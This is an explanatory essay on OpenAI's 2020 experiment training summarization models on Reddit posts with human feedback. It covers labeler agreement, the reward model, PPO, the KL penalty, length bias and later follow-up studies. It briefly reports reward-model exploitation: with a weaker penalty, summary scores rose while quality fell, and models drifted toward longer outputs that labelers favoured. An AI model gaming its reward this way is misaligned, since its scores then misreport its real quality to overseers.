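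Computing added to the cost. Reinforcement learning for the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that this put the system out of reach for many researchers.

Cost also kept the team from comparing human feedback fairly with imitation. The team would have had to pay labelers to write summaries for about as many hours as they had spent judging them, and then train a model on those summaries, which it decided was prohibitively expensive.

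Judgments of summaries are also noisy, which makes each one less useful. Even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and the wedding post shows why. One summary says the woman has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done, while the other says she thinks she'll turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

The researchers considered the first summary inaccurate, because she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They considered the second accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. (The researchers picked this example because it was difficult.)

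The style tasks would have suited the team better if it had mainly wanted cheap labels. For those tasks, labelers read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens followed by continuations of at most 24 tokens, and the models needed far fewer judgments.

### Other tasks the team could have used

Stiennon and colleagues thought their method could work for any task where people can compare outputs, such as dialogue, translation and question answering. Other researchers had already trained models on human feedback for dialogue and translation.

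The table below compares some of the options open in 2020. The analysis is retrospective and not the team's own, and several entries are rough judgments. "Room above imitation" means room for a model to do better than it would by copying how people usually do the task.

| Task | Does an automatic score fail? | Can a person check the output? | Time per judgment | Room above imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
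| Reddit summaries | Yes | Yes, by reading the post | Minutes | Yes, since many TL;DRs are poor |
| News summaries | Yes | Yes, by reading the article | Somewhat longer | Yes, but copying takes up most of it |
| Style continuation | Partly | Yes, at a glance | Seconds | Yes, but a model gets there quickly |
| Translation | Partly | Only if they know both languages | Short for a sentence | Less, if professionals wrote the references |
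| Dialogue | Yes | Tone yes, facts not always | Minutes for a long conversation | A lot |
| Question answering | Mainly for long answers | Sometimes only after research | Seconds to hours | A lot for long answers |
| Code | Less often, since tests catch many errors | Only if they can program | Minutes or more | A lot |

The ratings give some support for the choice of Reddit summaries. Labelers gave the reference TL;DRs a perfect overall score only 23% of the time, so a model that imitated them perfectly would still have plenty of room to improve.

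Style continuation was the easiest to label but too simple to test much. A cheerful story continuation has no source to misreport, and extra human judgments had hardly improved the models. Code is less suited to testing human feedback because running a program against a set of tests gives a fairly good automatic score, which reduces the need to learn one from people.

Translation seems to me the closest alternative. Its standard automatic score, BLEU, also measures word overlap with human-written references, and a single sentence doesn't take long to judge. But the researchers would have needed to know both languages to check the labelers' work. The copying problem of 2019 had given them good reason to want to check it, although they could presumably have chosen a language that some of them spoke.

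In its 2020 post, OpenAI gave the example of questions whose answers would take people a lot of research to verify, and said that collecting enough evaluations to train a model on them would take a long time. The team hoped to tackle such tasks later by giving people tools, possibly including AI, to help them evaluate answers. This is the closest the team came to saying that the time needed for each judgment affected which tasks it could use, but it was describing future work, not explaining why it had chosen summarization.

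Dialogue was probably the strongest alternative. Ziegler and colleagues had called interactive tasks particularly relevant to learning from human feedback, because the goal of a conversation is hard to define without the person taking part in it. They also expected models trained only by imitation to go wrong more easily in long conversations, as they moved further from the examples they had learned from. But someone judging dialogue may have to follow a whole conversation and look up facts that appear nowhere in it, while someone judging a Reddit summary can find everything they need in the post.

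## How the 2020 experiment worked

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues kept the outline of the 2019 experiment but changed most of the details. They used larger models, began with supervised training, collected comparisons in batches and trained the labelers themselves.

OpenAI's researchers chose one example post for their paper because it was short. In it, a 20-year-old man says he is going on his first ever date the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He met his date at a festival a few days earlier, and they plan to cycle to the beach, although the weather won't be good enough for swimming. He is nervous and wants tips on what to bring and what to do.

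### Two sets of posts

The team started with about 3 million posts from the TL;DR dataset and removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates. It also dropped posts on subjects such as suicide. Posts with titles beginning "Edit" or "Update" were removed too, because they usually made sense only to people who had read an earlier post. Together with the limits on forum and length, these filters left 287,790 posts.

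In a second round of filtering, the team removed TL;DRs that had too much profanity, began with something like "P.S.", or fell outside the range of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts in the final dataset. When the team later scored the discarded TL;DRs with its reward model, they averaged more than 0.5 points lower, so the length limits had also improved the quality of the examples.

The team used the smaller set for supervised training, which requires good reference summaries to imitate, and the larger set for reinforcement learning, which doesn't. It held back about 5% of each set for testing.

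Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They guessed that OpenAI had reused the smaller set for reinforcement learning, making about eight and a half passes through its 116,722 training posts. But according to the appendix to the 2020 paper, OpenAI used the larger set, which works out to fewer than four passes.

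A single forum, r/relationships, supplied 54% of the posts in the final dataset. The beach post comes from r/dating_advice, which supplied 2.4%.

### The supervised baseline

The models followed the design of GPT-3 and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI pretrained them on 200–300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned each one with a single pass through the posts and their TL;DRs. Each input contained the post, its title and the name of the forum.

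The larger supervised baseline's summary of the beach post is accurate. It includes the writer's plan to go to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and his question about what to bring and do, but it leaves out that this is his first date and that he is nervous.

The supervised baselines also supplied early summaries for labelers to compare, and the reward model and the policy both began as copies of one of these baselines. The main 2019 model had instead started reinforcement learning directly from pretrained GPT-2. Another 2019 model, which had supervised training before reinforcement learning, copied far less, so starting from a supervised model would probably have reduced copying in 2020 even if the labels had been no better.

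### How labelers compared summaries

The team defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can't read the post itself. Its instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance:

1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read.
3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
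5. Conciseness: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it sounds like the post.

The instructions gave no formula for trading these off and told labelers that they would pick this up through practice and feedback.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early labelers. They then wrote the instructions for everyone else. They recruited more labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. The recruits were paid to train on a shared set of posts, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

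The beach post shows why labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. The man's own TL;DR begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which sounds as if he has just left a long relationship and is dating again. In the post, he says he went three years with a girlfriend without ever going on a date. A labeler who read the post first might supply the right meaning without noticing that the summary was misleading.

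Labelers then read the post and compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Choosing between the man's TL;DR and the supervised baseline's summary would be hard, because his mentions the first date and his nerves but confuses the history, and the model's is accurate but misses the main point.

Most comparisons went to only one labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement and to show labelers where they differed. They sometimes did the same comparisons as the labelers. They also answered labelers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest labelers.

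In most batches, the team repeated one kind of comparison, between summaries from a supervised baseline and reference summaries, to check whether the labelers' standards were shifting. This was a sensible check because ratings had drifted in 2019. The share preferring the reference summaries stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the standards did not shift much during the project.

### What the agreement rates mean

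Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The labelers had apparently learned to apply the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did.

Both figures cover only pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, because the researchers had labeled more of these pairs than any other kind. For the whole training set, the team estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

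Some pairs of summaries were much harder to compare than others. Researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised baseline's summary with the reference summary, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning. When they discussed comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Many disagreements may therefore have come from details that one person had missed, although people can also persuade each other to agree.

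Disagreement among labelers limits how well any reward model can predict individual choices. If the labelers are interchangeable and two of them agree 72% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is between 72% and about 83%. It would be about 83% if labelers split 83 to 17 on every pair, which a model would reach by always picking the majority's favorite. It would be 72% if they all agreed on 44% of pairs and split evenly on the rest.

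Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on comparisons where the team had enough answers. The team still usually collected only one label per pair of summaries so that it could cover more pairs. It also found that discarding less confident labels made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but a bias shared by labelers and researchers would remain, and the agreement rates wouldn't reveal it.

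### The reward model

The reward model was a copy of the supervised baseline with a new output layer for the score, much as in 2019. The team trained it on the labelers' choices with this loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the score for summary $y$ of post $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first summary. The Atari and robot experiments used the same rule. The loss depends only on which summary the labeler chose, not on how strongly they preferred it.

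The paper gives no scores for the beach summaries, so suppose the reward model gives the man's TL;DR a 1 and the supervised baseline's summary a 0. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the man's version. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the labeler does prefer it, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the labeler picks the other summary.

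Training then changes the scores to reduce the loss. The size of each change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the summary the labeler rejected. When the gap between two scores is 1, choosing the higher-scoring summary widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and choosing the lower-scoring one narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If labelers prefer the higher-scoring summary in 73% of such cases, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1. The model can therefore learn a probability from individual choices.

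The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 5 points to every score would not change it. The team therefore shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

The order of the comparisons and the random starting values of the new layer affected each reward model's accuracy, so the team trained each model between 3 and 10 times and kept the version that did best on held-out comparisons. For this test, the team used only labels given with enough confidence that the researchers were expected to agree with them 80% of the time.

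### Four rounds of comparisons

The team trained four successive reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to that point. The totals below are sums of the label counts in the paper's appendix and come to slightly less than the 64,832 comparisons the team released.

| Reward model | Comparisons so far | New kinds of summary in the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,800 | Reference summaries and an early supervised model |
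| Second | 41,900 | Better supervised models, and the highest-scoring of several summaries |
| Third | 47,100 | The first policy from reinforcement learning |
| Fourth | 64,700 | Three policies trained against the third reward model |

Stiennon and colleagues call this data collection "offline" because each policy trained against a fixed reward model. But from one round to the next, they added comparisons that included summaries from newer policies. In the last round, about 12,100 of the roughly 17,600 added comparisons included a summary from a policy trained against the previous reward model.

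The researchers say they didn't plan the rounds in advance, but chose which models to sample from according to what seemed best at the time. They add that a simpler, more systematic procedure could probably reproduce their results.

### How PPO trains the policy

The policy writes a summary one token at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished text. If the summary of the beach post gets a high score, the training algorithm has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. The team used PPO, which repeats four steps:

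1. The policy writes a summary for each post in a batch. The batches contained 512 posts for the smaller model and 256 for the larger one.
2. The reward model scores each finished summary.
3. A second network, the value network, estimates after each token how much reward is still to come.
4. PPO makes tokens more probable if things went better than the value network expected, and less probable if they went worse.

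PPO trained the policy on each batch of summaries four times before the policy generated the next batch. The policy generated 1 million summaries in total, or about 3,900 batches for the larger model.

The value network makes it possible to give different tokens different amounts of credit. Let $V_t$ be its estimate just before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be any reward that arrives with that token. The surprise at token $t$ is

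$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

and the credit for the token, called its advantage, is

$$A_t = \delta_t + 0.95\,\delta_{t+1} + 0.95^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A token thus gets full credit for the surprise that comes with it and a shrinking share of later ones.

The larger human feedback model begins its summary of the beach post with "Going on my first ever date tomorrow". Suppose the value network predicts a score of 1.2 before the policy writes anything and 1.5 after those words, because summaries that state the main point early tend to score well. The opening tokens share the credit for the rise of 0.3. If the finished summary scores 1.8, the opening tokens also get some credit for the further rise of 0.3, but the later tokens get more.

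OpenAI's team initialized its value network with the reward model's parameters. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the value network behaved much like a reward model that scores every token.

In 2019, the policy and the value network shared parameters. The 2020 team tested both arrangements and got clearly higher rewards with separate networks. The value network has a lot to learn early in training, and changes to shared parameters can damage the policy's ability to write. Separate networks use more memory, however. Training the larger policy involved four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each: the policy, the value network, the reward model and an unchanged supervised baseline for the penalty.

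PPO also limits how much the policy can gain by changing on any one batch. Let $q_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. For each token, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(q_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(q_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose "first" had a 10% probability when the policy chose it, and it turned out to be a good choice. Raising the probability to 12% improves the objective, but going beyond that brings no further gain until the next batch. The limit is needed because the advantages describe how well the old policy did, and they become less reliable as the policy changes.

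In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 20%. Without any limit, it was −0.39 because training went very badly on one task. The 2020 paper doesn't give its clipping range, but Huang and colleagues also used 20%.

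The policy also had to learn to end its summaries, and OpenAI's released model always does so within 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end marker, as the 2019 team had done with summaries that lacked a suitable line break.

### The penalty for moving away from the baseline

Clipping limits each step, but many small steps in the same direction can still take the policy a long way. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

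$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the 2019 formula, except that it compares the policy, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$, with the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, instead of the original GPT-2. The average of the logarithm is now the policy's KL divergence from that baseline.

For the final policies, the team set $\beta$ to 0.05. The larger policy ended up 14 nats from its baseline, so the average penalty was 0.05 × 14, or 0.7 points. If the beach summary scores 1.8 and its penalty is the average 0.7, its full reward is 1.1. The smaller policy ended up 18 nats from its baseline, so its average penalty was 0.9 points.

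A divergence of 14 nats means that a typical summary is about 1.2 million times as probable under the policy as under the baseline. Because token probabilities multiply, a 40-token summary reaches that ratio if each token is only about 1.4 times as probable.

Moving 14 nats is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than 0.7. When one summary scores 0.7 higher than another, the reward model predicts a 67% chance that a labeler will prefer it.

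Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring and discourages it from collapsing into one way of writing. When the policy puts nearly all its probability on one summary, the ratio of that summary's probability under the policy to its probability under the baseline becomes large, and so does the penalty. A summary that is less probable under the policy than under the baseline gets a small bonus.

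The other purpose is to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, because its scores are less reliable for other kinds of text.

With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty still leaves a strong incentive to pursue small gains in score. Ziegler and colleagues gave a formula for the policy that would maximize the full reward. Adapted to the 2020 setup, it is

$$\pi^{\text{best}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

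If two summaries are equally probable under the baseline and their scores differ by 0.1, the reward model predicts that labelers would choose the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. The ideal policy would still write that summary about 7.4 times as often as the other, because $e^{0.1/0.05} \approx 7.4$.

PPO doesn't necessarily reach the theoretical best policy. In a 2019 test that used the classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward, the policy was still well short of it after producing 2 million outputs, and the 2020 policies produced half as many. How far a policy moves therefore depends on the amount of training as well as on $\beta$.

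### Why a fixed reward model worked this time

In 2020, each policy trained from start to finish against a fixed reward model, and the method worked. The 2017 experiments had seemed to rule this out, because the endless rallies in Pong led Christiano and colleagues to conclude that human feedback generally has to continue while the policy learns.

The repeated batches explain part of this. The team's three policies from the third round had moved 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from their baseline. Labelers then judged these policies' summaries, and about 4,700 of their comparisons included at least one summary from the policy that had moved 19 nats. The team trained the fourth reward model on these comparisons before training the final policies, which moved 14 and 18 nats, so the reward model's training data already included summaries from a policy that had moved at least as far. This didn't guarantee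 that it would score the new summaries correctly, because two policies can move the same distance in different directions.

The 2017 agents began with random behavior, so the earliest comparisons showed little of what a competent player does, and there was no reason to keep the agents close to where they started. The 2020 policies began as models that could already write a reasonable summary, and the penalty discouraged them from moving far from those models. When the team weakened the penalty enough in a separate test, summaries got worse even as their scores rose.

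The penalty probably wasn't enough by itself. The 2019 experiment also used a penalty, and labelers still preferred the model trained with continuing feedback to the one trained only on judgments of GPT-2's original outputs. However, the 2019 comparison was noisy. Training a final policy with the same penalty but using only comparisons of supervised summaries would separate the two explanations, but Stiennon and colleagues didn't do this.

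The 6.7-billion-parameter policy came closest to such a test. Its reward model was trained on labelers' judgments of summaries, including some from supervised models of that size, but all the reinforcement-learning policies in the training data had 1.3 billion parameters.

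## The 2020 results against supervised models

Stiennon and colleagues tested the finished models by having them summarize Reddit posts that weren't in the training data. For each post, labelers chose between a model's summary and the author's own TL;DR. A model that wrote summaries as well as the Reddit authors did would win 50% of the time.

| Parameters | Training | Preferred to the reference summary |
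|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | Imitation only | 43% |
| 1.3 billion | Human feedback | 61% |
| 6.7 billion | Human feedback | 70% |

(In its blog post, OpenAI gives the size of the largest model as 12 billion.)

The smaller human feedback model easily outscored a supervised model with 13 billion parameters, ten times as many. The scores come from comparing each model's summaries with the TL;DRs, not with the other model's summaries. If preferences follow the formula behind the reward model, labelers would pick the smaller model's summary over the larger model's about 67% of the time.

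A supervised model learns to write what a Reddit author would have written, so a perfect imitator would only tie with the TL;DRs. A supervised model can sometimes beat its references. Every model in this test always chose the most probable next token, which can filter out individual writers' odd mistakes, and on news articles T5 had beaten the reference summaries it learned from. But making a supervised model larger mainly makes it a better imitator, whereas human feedback changes what the model is trained to produce.

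Stiennon and colleagues also disclosed that their supervised baselines had a small disadvantage. They had stored the baselines' parameters at lower precision than those of the human feedback models and forgot to correct for this before the final evaluation. They estimated that correcting it would have helped less than making the baselines 20% larger, a small effect compared with that of a tenfold difference in size.

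### Longer summaries won more often

The human feedback models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit authors did. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and during training the models drifted toward the team's 48-token limit.

The post about the beach date is a mild example. The man's own TL;DR has 21 words, the larger supervised baseline's summary has 25, and the larger human feedback model's has 28. The human feedback model's summary includes the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and the man's nerves, which all help the reader, but it also ends with an unhelpful "Thanks!"

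A longer summary can cover more of the post, but whether that is worth the extra reading depends on what the summary is for. The team had chosen the 48-token limit itself, and a model that learned only to fill the available space would have gained an advantage without learning much about summarizing. The team therefore estimated how often each model would have won if both summaries had been the same length.

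It did this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. The prediction used only two pieces of information, which systems wrote the summaries and how long the summaries were:

$$P(\text{labeler prefers A to B}) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

$q_A$ and $q_B$ are the estimated qualities of the two systems, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $c$ measures how much labelers favor longer summaries. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, as it does in the reward model. After fitting $q_A$, $q_B$ and $c$ to the labelers' choices, the team set the length term to zero, as if $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ were equal.

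Adjusting for length lowered the larger human feedback model's score against the reference summaries from 70% to about 65%. In the formula, 70% corresponds to a total of 0.85 and 65% to a total of 0.62, so length contributed about 0.23. If $c$ were 1, a summary would gain that much by being 26% longer than the one it was compared with.

Length mattered more in the comparison with the supervised baseline, where it explained about a third of the human feedback model's lead at 6.7 billion parameters. The drop from 70% to 65% is too small to account for this, so adjusting for length must also have raised the baseline's score, presumably because the baseline's summaries were shorter than the TL;DRs.

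The method assumes that extra length helps every system equally, which may not be true. On news articles, for example, extra length was associated with a much larger gain for lead-3 than for the reference summaries. But the larger human feedback model beat both the supervised baseline and the TL;DRs at every summary length the team plotted, so although length clearly inflated the headline figure, it was not the main reason for the win.

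A year later, the team found a simpler remedy while working on summarizing novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) told labelers to judge how well each summary used its length, so a 200-token summary had to achieve more than a 100-token one to win. Length no longer had a significant effect on the ratings, and the models didn't often reach their length limits.

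### Better coverage, without more copying

To find out what had improved, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to rate summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- Coverage: how much of the post's important information the summary includes.
- Accuracy: whether the post supports what the summary states. Any unsupported statement, however small, limited the rating to 5.
- Coherence: how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
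- Overall quality: how well the summary represents the post.

The human feedback models beat the supervised baselines on all four ratings, with the clearest gain in coverage. All the models were already good at coherence. Across models, overall ratings closely tracked coverage, which suggests labelers cared a lot about it.

The larger human feedback model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. Labelers had a high standard for perfect scores, but more than half of the human feedback model's summaries still had room for improvement, and some were inaccurate.

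Extra length helps coverage more than any other quality, so the length problem affects these ratings too. Length is a less likely explanation for the improvement in accuracy, because a longer summary has more room for mistakes.

Copying doesn't explain the results either. In 2019, the main human feedback model copied 71% of its sentences on Reddit. The 2020 models did not copy to anything like that extent. The overlap in neighboring word pairs between summary and post was 46% for the larger human feedback model and 49% for the supervised baseline of the same size. The overlap for the smaller human feedback model was a little higher than for its baseline, at 53% against 49%.

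### The labelers judged a model trained on their own preferences

The final evaluation apparently used the same pool of labelers as the training data, which makes the result less surprising. The supervised baseline was trained to imitate Reddit authors, and labelers gave its summaries perfect scores about as often as the Reddit authors' own. The human feedback model was trained to write summaries the labelers would like, and they liked its summaries more. Any other result would have meant a serious problem with the training.

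The same arrangement had hidden the copying problem in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues had a better defense this time because they had checked the labelers' judgments against their own. In the evaluation that produced the main results, labelers agreed with researchers and with each other at the same rate, 73%, with standard errors of 3 and 2 percentage points respectively. If the labelers had shared a taste that the researchers didn't, they should have agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as the 2019 labelers probably had on Reddit posts.

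This is good evidence that the model had learned what the researchers wanted. But the researchers had spent months teaching the labelers their own standard, so the check can't show whether anyone else would agree. There were also fairly few labelers. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and most had a university degree.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) trained a small Google language model on OpenAI's comparisons and had their own evaluators rank its summaries. The evaluators preferred them to a supervised version's summaries 73% of the time and to the Reddit authors' TL;DRs 80% of the time. The model wrote longer summaries than the supervised version, but still did better after a correction for length.

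In the Google experiment, a model trained on the preferences of OpenAI's labelers also pleased people who hadn't helped collect them, which shows that those preferences were not unique to the labelers. The experiment used a different starting model and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, so it isn't a second evaluation of OpenAI's own models.

### Reddit authors set a low standard

OpenAI acknowledged in its blog post that its models had probably not reached human-level performance, because people can write better summaries than the TL;DRs. Most Reddit authors wrote these quickly and without pay, in a line or two at the end of a post.

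For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired experienced annotators to write ideal summaries, of at most 48 tokens, for posts from the same dataset. Evaluators preferred these to the original TL;DRs 72% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points.

That is very close to the 70% that OpenAI's larger model achieved, but the two figures come from different judges in different experiments. Neither experiment compared the model's summaries with the annotators', so the similar figures don't show that the model matched careful human writers.

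Scheurer and colleagues did compare their own models with the annotators, and matching them took a lot of work. They began with versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, 26 times as many as OpenAI's larger human feedback model. Annotators criticized a model's summaries, the model revised the summaries using the criticisms, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on the revisions. The trained model then wrote 64 summaries for each post, and a reward model trained on comparisons picked one.

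Evaluators preferred the chosen summary to the annotator's about 51% of the time. Using only the written criticisms or only the comparisons gave worse results. These findings make it more likely that the 2020 model summarized less well than careful human writers, although OpenAI had trained its reward model on about 13 times as many comparisons.

### Paying people to write summaries instead

The quality of the annotators' summaries also complicates the comparison with supervised learning. OpenAI paid for thousands of hours of judgments to train its human feedback models, while its supervised baselines learned from summaries that Reddit authors had written for free. A model that perfectly imitated the paid annotators' summaries would presumably beat the TL;DRs about 72% of the time, about as often as the larger human feedback model did. Some of the advantage of human feedback could therefore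 have come from paying for better data rather than from learning through comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues recognized this but considered a fair test too expensive.

A NeurIPS reviewer made a related complaint that the paper hardly compared its models with other researchers' summarizers, and particularly wanted to see PEGASUS, a Google model built for summarization. In its reply, the team pointed out that PEGASUS had done worse than the reference summaries on posts from one of the same Reddit forums, where the team's own model had done better than them. It also argued that comparisons with much smaller models would be uninformative. This is a reasonable defense of the choice of baselines, but it doesn't help answer the question of money, because PEGASUS had also learned from the Reddit authors' summaries.

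The team ran the missing comparison a year later, using novels. Wu and colleagues had labelers summarize passages from the beginnings of books, typically about 600 tokens long, and had the same group compare summaries written by models. They trained some 6-billion-parameter models only to imitate the labelers' summaries. They trained others on half as many summaries, then used reinforcement learning with an equal number of comparisons.

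Reading a passage and writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes. A comparison took about 1.8 minutes, partly because labelers usually made three comparisons after reading a passage once. The hours below are calculated from these times.

| Training data | Labeler hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | About 1,080 | Baseline |
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | About 690 | About the same as the 10,000 summaries |
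| 20,000 written summaries | About 2,170 | Baseline |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | About 1,380 | Significantly better than the 20,000 summaries |

In both cases, the mixture took about a third less labeler time. With the smaller amount of data, a comparison was about as useful as a written summary, and the time saved came from comparisons being quicker to collect. With the larger amount, a comparison was more useful, since written summaries brought diminishing returns, probably because the model could already imitate the labelers fairly well.

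This is the best evidence on the missing baseline, and it largely supports the 2020 team. It also weakens the objection that labelers were judging a model trained on their own preferences. Here the supervised models had learned from the same labelers' writing, so both kinds of model could learn what the labelers liked, and the one trained on comparisons still did better.

If the 2020 Reddit comparisons took between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, labelers working at the 2021 speed could have written roughly 18,000 to 92,000 summaries in the same time. Most of that range is above the point where comparisons became more valuable than written summaries for books. However, passages from novels differ from Reddit posts, and labelers spent longer on each comparison in 2020. A supervised model trained on tens of thousands of good Reddit summaries would probably have come much closer to the human feedback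 model than the published baselines did.

The experiment also doesn't suggest replacing written summaries altogether. Every model that learned from comparisons had first learned to imitate several thousand summaries.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found a similar pattern on Reddit posts. They trained models on fixed totals of up to 20,000 examples, varying the split between written summaries and OpenAI's comparisons. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and learned from the comparisons by direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. Below 1,000 examples, using only written summaries worked best. With more data, the best results came from using mostly comparisons. For instance, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written summaries, worked as well as training on 20,000 with three-quarters written summaries.

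This study used Reddit posters' own TL;DRs as its written summaries, so it has the same weakness as the 2020 baselines. Raghavendra and colleagues treated the TL;DRs as if someone had paid for them, but paid annotators would have written better ones. They also used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge the results. The study is useful for showing how the best mixture changes as the budget grows, but not for showing how comparisons fare against good written summaries.

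By 2026, a buyer could also have a language model make the judgments. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's Reddit comparisons with synthetic ones, for which one language model wrote the posts and summaries and another chose between the summaries. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about 2 cents.

Three models were trained on each kind of data, first to imitate the preferred summaries and then with DPO. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first $100 spent. Human data did not match synthetic data, even with a budget of $13,000. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data.

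A small amount of human data made another model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and recovered only after about 6,000.

A language model also judged these results. It was a different model from the one that had labeled the synthetic data, but the two may well share preferences about summaries. When two of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions, one agreed with it 78% of the time and the other 66%, while they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The exact budgets are also uncertain because the price of a human comparison comes from a different project, but a 60-fold difference in price leaves a lot of room for error.

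This makes the original question, whether to pay people to write summaries or to compare them, somewhat less important in practice for a task this simple. It has no bearing on whether OpenAI made the right choice in 2020, when no available language model could have replaced the labelers.

### Human feedback or a bigger model

The 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger human feedback model covered only one run. The NeurIPS reviewer who had asked about PEGASUS assumed the team had repeated the process many times during development.

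OpenAI argued that its method was more cost-effective than building larger models for getting high-quality results on a specific task. Its figures broadly support this if the larger model still has to be trained. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If each GPU performed 30 trillion operations per second, pretraining the 13-billion-parameter model on 200–300 billion tokens would have taken roughly 6,000 to 9,000 GPU-days, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model about half that. The real speed could easily have been twice as high or half as high. Adding reinforcement learning to the smaller model would then have taken about a tenth as much GPU time as the extra pretraining needed to double its size.

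The calculation is very different if someone has already pretrained the larger model, as OpenAI had. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on the TL;DRs would have taken only about two GPU-days by the same estimate, so reinforcement learning used far more compute. It also required thousands of hours of labeling, which the GPU figures don't include, and it produced a model specialized in summaries, whereas a larger pretrained model can be the starting point for many other tasks.

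The 13-billion-parameter supervised model was cheaper to train than the 1.3-billion-parameter human feedback model, but it wrote worse summaries. Evaluators preferred the Reddit authors' summaries to its summaries more often than not. The human feedback model also needed only about a tenth as much computing to write each summary, so the total saving grows with use.

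## Transfer from Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also used their Reddit models to summarize CNN/DM news articles, with no further training. The models' input was limited to 512 tokens, as it was for posts. CNN articles in the dataset average about 760 words and Daily Mail articles about 650, according to Goyal, Li and Durrett in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), so the models often received only about half of an article. This probably did little harm, because journalists put the main facts first. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a model on the CNN/DM reference summaries, with a limit of 1,999 tokens.

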